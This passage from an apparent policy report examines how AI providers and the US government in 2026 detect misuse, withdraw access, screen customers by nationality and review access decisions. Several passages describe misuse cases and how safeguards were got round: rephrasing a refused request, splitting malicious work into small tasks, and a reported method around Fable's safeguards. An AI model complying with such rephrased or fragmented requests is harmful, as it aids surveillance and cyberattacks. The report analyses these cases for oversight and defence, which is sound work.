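| Russian-speaking media coordinator producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Not published; output was daily | A tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group |
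| Kenyan marketer writing political posts that looked spontaneous | Several sessions; dates not published | A tip from OpenAI |
| French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | At least 11 weeks | An investigation of influence operations in the region |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Not published | An internal investigation of suspected weapons work |
| Procurement manager in Moscow | Not published | Breaches of its rules on use and location |
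| Chinese studio running fake dating profiles | At least two weeks | Not published |
| Attackers linked to ShinyHunters | About three weeks on one stolen key | Not published |
| Attacker seeking an unreleased Claude model | About four days for the attacks on 30 AI companies | Not published |
| Consultant building a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Not published | Not published |

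The figure for the French agency is a minimum, because its sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025 and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. In most of the other cases, Anthropic doesn't say when the misuse began, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly it responded.

Two of the ten cases began with outside tips. Some misuse produces evidence that others can find, such as political posts. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer also shows the value of sharing information between providers, since the marketer had returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier ban.

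Safeguards that check each request remain useful even without stored data. The virology platform used a zero data retention service to hide its customers' content, but Anthropic still found the platform because a safeguard blocked a grant application. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, which probably gave investigators more to examine. If the developers had avoided those accounts, Anthropic might have seen little beyond the blocked request.

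The same safeguards missed other misuse. Claude refused a Chinese police academy student's first request for a report on suppressing unrest, then helped after the student rephrased it. The resulting guidance named ten private citizens as targets for state control. In another case, Claude refused nine of an Iranian attacker's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the attacker split the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how long either activity lasted or how the company discovered it.

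Anthropic's broader study of cyberattackers, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), scored 832 banned accounts from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude had contributed and how much damage had resulted or could result. It added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim wouldn't score zero.

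The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year-long study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent everyone Anthropic banned.

Skill and level of activity only partly explained which users were most dangerous. Technical skill was weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28). The attackers behind the Claude Code espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, although they used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. They stood out because they had built a system that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human help.

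The strongest warning sign was lateral movement, using one compromised computer to reach others on the same network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, and they scored 56 on average, compared with 47 for the whole group. But authorised penetration testers also routinely move through networks, so a provider that uses this sign to find attackers among its general users will flag many approved testers. For those customers, it needs to look for departures from the approved work, such as an unlisted target or a sudden rise in activity at night.

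OpenAI has published similar threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks. The totals can't show which company monitors better, because a company that looks harder will find more misuse, and each company chooses how to group accounts into a case.

Both companies report their own successes and can't count the misuse they missed. Anthropic also can't see what happens once a customer takes the results elsewhere, so it relies on outside evidence to measure the damage. Providers could test their monitoring the same way as their vetting, by having testers carry out harmless imitations of these operations, and publish how many the monitoring caught and how long detection took.

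### How providers withdraw access

Under its terms, Anthropic can withdraw security access at its sole discretion. The terms don't guarantee advance notice or describe a separate appeal process. Rejected applicants can reapply, but the terms don't specify whether removed customers can.

A provider has a good reason not to promise notice every time it withdraws access, because a ransomware gang given a week's warning could use the week to finish its attack. But if the provider mistakes an honest security team for an attacker and cuts off its access without warning during a break-in, the provider may help the intruder.

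Access tiers let a provider restrict a customer without removing it. If a provider suspects that a security testing firm is attacking a server without permission, it could immediately move the firm to a tier limited to defensive work and give it two days to produce the server owner's written consent. If the firm refused, the provider would have a stronger reason to remove it than the original alert gave.

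An appeal is harder when the provider holds no records. Under OpenAI's system, a customer that wants to contest a decision can share the relevant content. A software company may find this easy, but a law firm may have no right to disclose a client's documents. An independent reviewer whom both sides trust could examine the records on the firm's premises and tell OpenAI only whether they support the alert.

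Withdrawing access stops future help, but the customer keeps everything they have already made with the model. The consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes reports on any phone number without requiring a court order from the officer. The system ran on local computers with other AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's development work but not the surveillance. The engineers in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. In such cases, withdrawal may be largely useless if the provider takes even a few weeks to detect the misuse.

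A banned customer may also go elsewhere. The virology platform used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, and after the ban its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected AI companies, which is probably the best available response, but it couldn't force them to act.

### When the customer is too valuable to lose

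Under US law, a government that substantially violates the terms of an arms transfer can lose the right to further American weapons. The State Department must investigate possible violations and report serious ones to Congress. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents, but the State Department had reported only three violations since 2019. It couldn't show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents met the legal test.

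GAO attributes much of this to poor procedure. The State Department had not told military staff abroad which incidents to report, and it had no fixed steps or deadlines for investigations. In one case officials collected evidence and worked with the embassy to resolve the problem, while in another they did nothing. Officials may also be reluctant to find a violation because they could then have to stop arming an ally.

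A separate GAO audit of firearms exports found a more direct conflict of interest. The US Commerce Department sometimes relies on trade promotion staff to check foreign buyers. An official could introduce an American gun maker to a distributor, then have to decide whether that distributor is trustworthy. The department had no guidance on how to separate the two jobs.

An AI provider faces a similar conflict if the manager who earns a bonus from a customer's contract also helps decide whether to suspend it. Suspension would end the revenue immediately, and the people whom continued access might harm are usually strangers to the manager. The customer can also threaten to move all its business to a competitor, including work that raised no concerns. Microsoft withdrew some services from a military customer but kept supplying others, which shows that a company can act without ending the whole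 relationship.

Anthropic's published cases provide little evidence about how it would treat a major customer. The banned users and accounts included freelancers, a single subscriber in Mali and networks of fraudulent accounts, and none of the ten cases in the table involves a large company with a known, negotiated contract. Closing the banned accounts may have cost Anthropic some revenue, but probably far less than losing a large bank or cloud company would.

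A provider can prepare for that decision before it has a valuable customer to protect. It could let its safety staff suspend access for a few days without the sales team's approval, and require written reasons from any executive who restores access early, as it would from one who overrules the safety staff on an approval. It could also put these steps in every contract, so that large customers couldn't claim special treatment and small ones would know what to expect. To judge whether the rule worked, outsiders would need to know how often the provider suspended customers of different sizes, how long the suspensions lasted, and how many ended after an executive overruled the safety staff.

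## Government control over who gets access, and review of the decisions

AI companies chose their own customers until the summer of 2026, when the US government began to influence who could use the most capable models. It issued a formal order to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. A customer who loses access because of an order can challenge it in court, but a request that the provider agreed to is much harder to challenge.

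### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review with four steps:

1. Officials test a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
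3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early.

A May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), while some people in the industry wanted 14. The order says that its section on these reviews does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

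### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in News Times, 2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

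Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests reach a model through a customer's own software rather than from a logged-in person. If a bank's internal tool sends every employee's questions through one API key, the provider can identify the bank but can't tell whether the employee asking is Canadian or American.

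The government and Anthropic described the emergency differently. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, that the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Two other claims support Anthropic's account, though both come from the company itself. It says that weaker models were later found to be able to do the same work, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed its safeguards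 were extraordinarily strong.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal basis at least plausible. Other lawyers were more doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

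The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against one defense the department might raise, which is that access gives away the technology by making distillation possible. Under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

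Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about this new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The group comprised over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's international Glasswing partners had to keep waiting. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day.

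By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, and provide computing power for government research. The controls ended a week after the lawsuit began, which left open whether the department had the power to impose them.

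### GPT-5.6 Sol and the disputed approvals

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on the same day as the Mythos exemption. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. It planned a general release within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would have to approve preview customers case by case.

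In July 2026, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases.

The government probably had an effective veto over Sol's first customers, whether or not it called its decisions approvals. Altman's reported message is hard to reconcile with a government that was only being kept informed. OpenAI also had good reason to treat a request as an instruction, because its main competitor's best models had just gone offline as a result of a government letter. The denial may still be accurate in a narrow sense, since officials could, for instance, object to a name and leave the company to remove it without ever signing an approval.

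OpenAI warned at the time that this kind of access shouldn't become the default. By December, providers were again deciding most applications for special access themselves, although the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest security tier.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA work with companies to collect reports of flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Gold Eagle doesn't decide who may use an AI model, but its members may learn about dangerous flaws before others do, and an attacker who got into its files would find flaws that hadn't been fixed yet. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted that the announcement didn't make clear how a company could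 join or how the clearinghouse would protect the information it received.

US officials finished the framework for reviewing new models by 1 August and presented it to large AI companies three days later, but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework using accounts from people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review. While they examine a model, the developer may have to limit its own employees' access to it.

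Models with published weights appear to be exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework therefore leaves out the one kind of release a developer can't take back. Including these models might have achieved little, though, because the ones that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

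The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it appears to have been unpublished in December too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies trying to become trusted partners without knowing how the programme works.

### Nationality as a measure of risk

The June directive sorted users by nationality, while customer vetting assesses what each end user is likely to do. A nationality rule and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies are both easier to apply than a judgement about each user, and both guard against governments that can compel people to cooperate.

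But the directive applied to "foreign persons", a very broad category. Under the export rules, it includes any company incorporated abroad and anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident. A Russian citizen with permanent residence in Texas could therefore have kept access to Fable, while a British security researcher in London or a Canadian hospital could not. A shell company registered in Delaware would also have counted as American, no matter who secretly owned it.

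Suppose 10,000 people apply for special access. Of these, 4,000 are foreign nationals, including 200 from a short list of hostile countries. Ten applicants are malicious. Five are from the listed countries, three are from other foreign countries and two are American. The individual check again catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones.

| Rule | Malicious applicants refused, on average | Honest applicants refused |
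|---|---|---|
| Refuse all foreign nationals | 8 | 3,992 |
| Refuse nationals of the listed countries | 5 | 195 |
| Check everyone individually | 9 | About 500 |
| Refuse nationals of the listed countries and check everyone else | 9.5 | About 685 |

In this invented example, foreigners make up 40% of the applicants and 80% of the malicious ones, which favours screening by nationality. Even so, refusing all foreigners turns away about eight times as many honest people as the individual check does, and stops fewer malicious ones.

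The last rule is harder to dismiss. On average, it stops 0.5 more malicious applicants than individual checks alone and refuses about 185 more honest ones. That is worthwhile if one misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest customer does good, but not if it does 100 times as much. A short list of countries can therefore be useful evidence when the potential harm is very large and applicants from those countries are much more likely to be malicious. However, the calculation assumes that nobody lies about nationality, and spies are more likely to lie about it than students.

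Individual checks weren't realistic for Fable, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. For a public model, the alternative to sorting people by nationality is to rely on safeguards that apply to everyone, and the June dispute was really about whether those safeguards were good enough. Mythos already had a restricted group of customers, so the government could have assessed organisations from the start. It took that approach two weeks later, when it exempted the trusted partners and let their foreign employees use the model too.

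### When the government is the customer

The Defense Department was already in conflict with Anthropic. Bove reports that Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Officials normally use this label for suppliers whose products an enemy could exploit to spy on or sabotage military systems. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June.

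Supporters of the department's position can argue that an elected government should decide how its armed forces operate, within limits set by legislators and courts. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and voters can't remove them. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in an emergency. If a provider can refuse a task or switch off a hosted model because it disapproves of an operation, it has a veto over that operation. A department that bought from five companies might have to follow five different sets of company rules.

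A supplier can answer that nobody has to buy its product and that it may know better than the buyer when the product is unreliable. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should try to prevent harm linked to their products, with no exception for government customers. A rule that a supplier must accept any lawful use would also give little protection against misuse where a government can change the law or classify the evidence. Microsoft would have had weaker grounds for cutting off some of its services to the Israeli defence ministry without its ban on mass surveillance.

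A government that rejects a supplier's conditions can reasonably buy from someone else, and the supplier's unreliability is a good reason to do so. Penalising the supplier is harder to justify, because ending the contract already removes the risk that the supplier will interfere with an operation. The threat of a penalty would also make providers least willing to refuse the customers with the most power to harm people.

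The June directive made that threat more credible. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the directive by celebrating having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. This doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment, since Amazon's researchers had reported a genuine way around the safeguards. But a government will struggle to convince anyone that it is regulating a company neutrally when it is also an angry customer of that company. The Arms Trade Treaty requires an exporter's assessment to be objective and non-discriminatory. The department could have shown that its decision met this standard by publishing a rule that covered every model above the same threshold, and Mayer Brown describes an existing category in the export rules that the department could have used.

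A contract could settle some of these disagreements before they become urgent. It could list the prohibited uses, require the supplier to give notice before cutting off access during an operation, and name a judge or inspector with security clearance to decide disputes. The supplier would give up some control, and the government would have to let an outsider see how it uses the model.

### Who can review a decision?

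If a provider refuses access to a small testing firm that meets every published requirement, the firm's options depend on who made the decision and whether anyone recorded it.

| | British arms licences | Providers' own access programmes | US selection of trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published, with a threshold for refusal | Required evidence published, but no threshold for risk | Unpublished |
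| Figures on refusals | Published, with reasons | None | None |
| Challenge by the applicant | Possible in court | Another application; appeals for some ID checks | No new legal rights under the June order |
| Outside scrutiny | Parliament, courts and campaigners | Auditors, from the end of 2026 | Questions from Congress and the press |

British courts are reluctant to overrule ministers on arms exports, but they can examine how officials reached a decision. Anthropic has sole discretion over security access, which is normal for a private company because companies can usually choose their customers. This discretion is a bigger problem when only two or three companies offer a capability that a firm needs to compete.

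Informal government involvement makes review harder still. Legion LegalTech was able to sue 11 days after the June directive because there was a letter signed by a department and a legal basis to dispute. If OpenAI left a security firm out of the Sol preview, it could tell the firm that it was following the government's request, while the White House could say that it doesn't approve releases. The firm would have trouble proving who had refused it and on what grounds.

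The June order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Such clauses are routine, and they don't stop people from suing under other laws. But a partner that was refused access would first have to show that the government had made a decision.

Outside auditors could provide some scrutiny. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

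The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

- by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

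Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. None of the listed commitments mentions decisions about customers, so an auditor could complete the job without reviewing any applications for access. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it.

An audit of access decisions would be fairly cheap. The auditor could draw 200 refusals at random and have experienced reviewers decide each case again without seeing the original decision. If they disagreed with 20 of the refusals, the estimated rate of wrongful refusal would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 15%. The auditor could do the same with approvals, taking extra cases from the largest customers to see whether revenue had affected the decisions. The findings would be most useful if the company published them, or at least sent them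 to its board before the sales staff could comment.

A refused applicant also needs to know why. A provider could say whether the applicant had failed to prove its identity, sent too little evidence of past work or presented too high a risk. These reasons would help honest firms fix their applications but would also help dishonest ones, so a provider might fully explain which documents were missing but not disclose how it had detected a forgery. A reviewer who had no part in the first decision could then consider any appeal.

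### Secrecy and the advantage to large companies

The government has good reasons to keep some details secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from a published benchmark which attacks American models can carry out, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to choose which organisations' logins to steal, and the April breach of Mythos shows that this danger is real.

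These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, argues that the framework is a rulebook for protecting the public and can't work if only technology companies know what it says. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the group and the Center for Democracy and Technology had led a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to do the work in the open instead of leaving it to the national security agencies.

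The White House could publish its rules and figures without revealing sensitive evidence, as Britain does with arms licences. It could release the definition of a covered model, the qualifications for a trusted partner, the number of organisations accepted and refused, and how to appeal, without helping hackers much. The test questions and the organisations' names could stay secret.

The coalition also argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies. Officials previewed the framework to a selected group and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, so the large companies could prepare for a review whose rules their competitors hadn't seen. A 30-day wait is harder on a start-up with one model than on a company with several on sale.

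Open models are exempt from the review, so their developers avoid the delay, which should help them catch up. But some of these developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A cautious bank might well prefer a reviewed model, even if the review covered only hacking risks and didn't show that the model was better.

The advantage to large customers is easier to see. A trusted partner can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own systems while its competitors wait for access. To help smaller organisations, the June order directs officials to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If the government published the number of trusted partners by size and industry, outsiders could see whether that help had reached these organisations.

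The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI expected the Sol preview to last weeks. That delay is modest for most businesses but could be serious for a hospital whose software has a flaw that attackers can already exploit.
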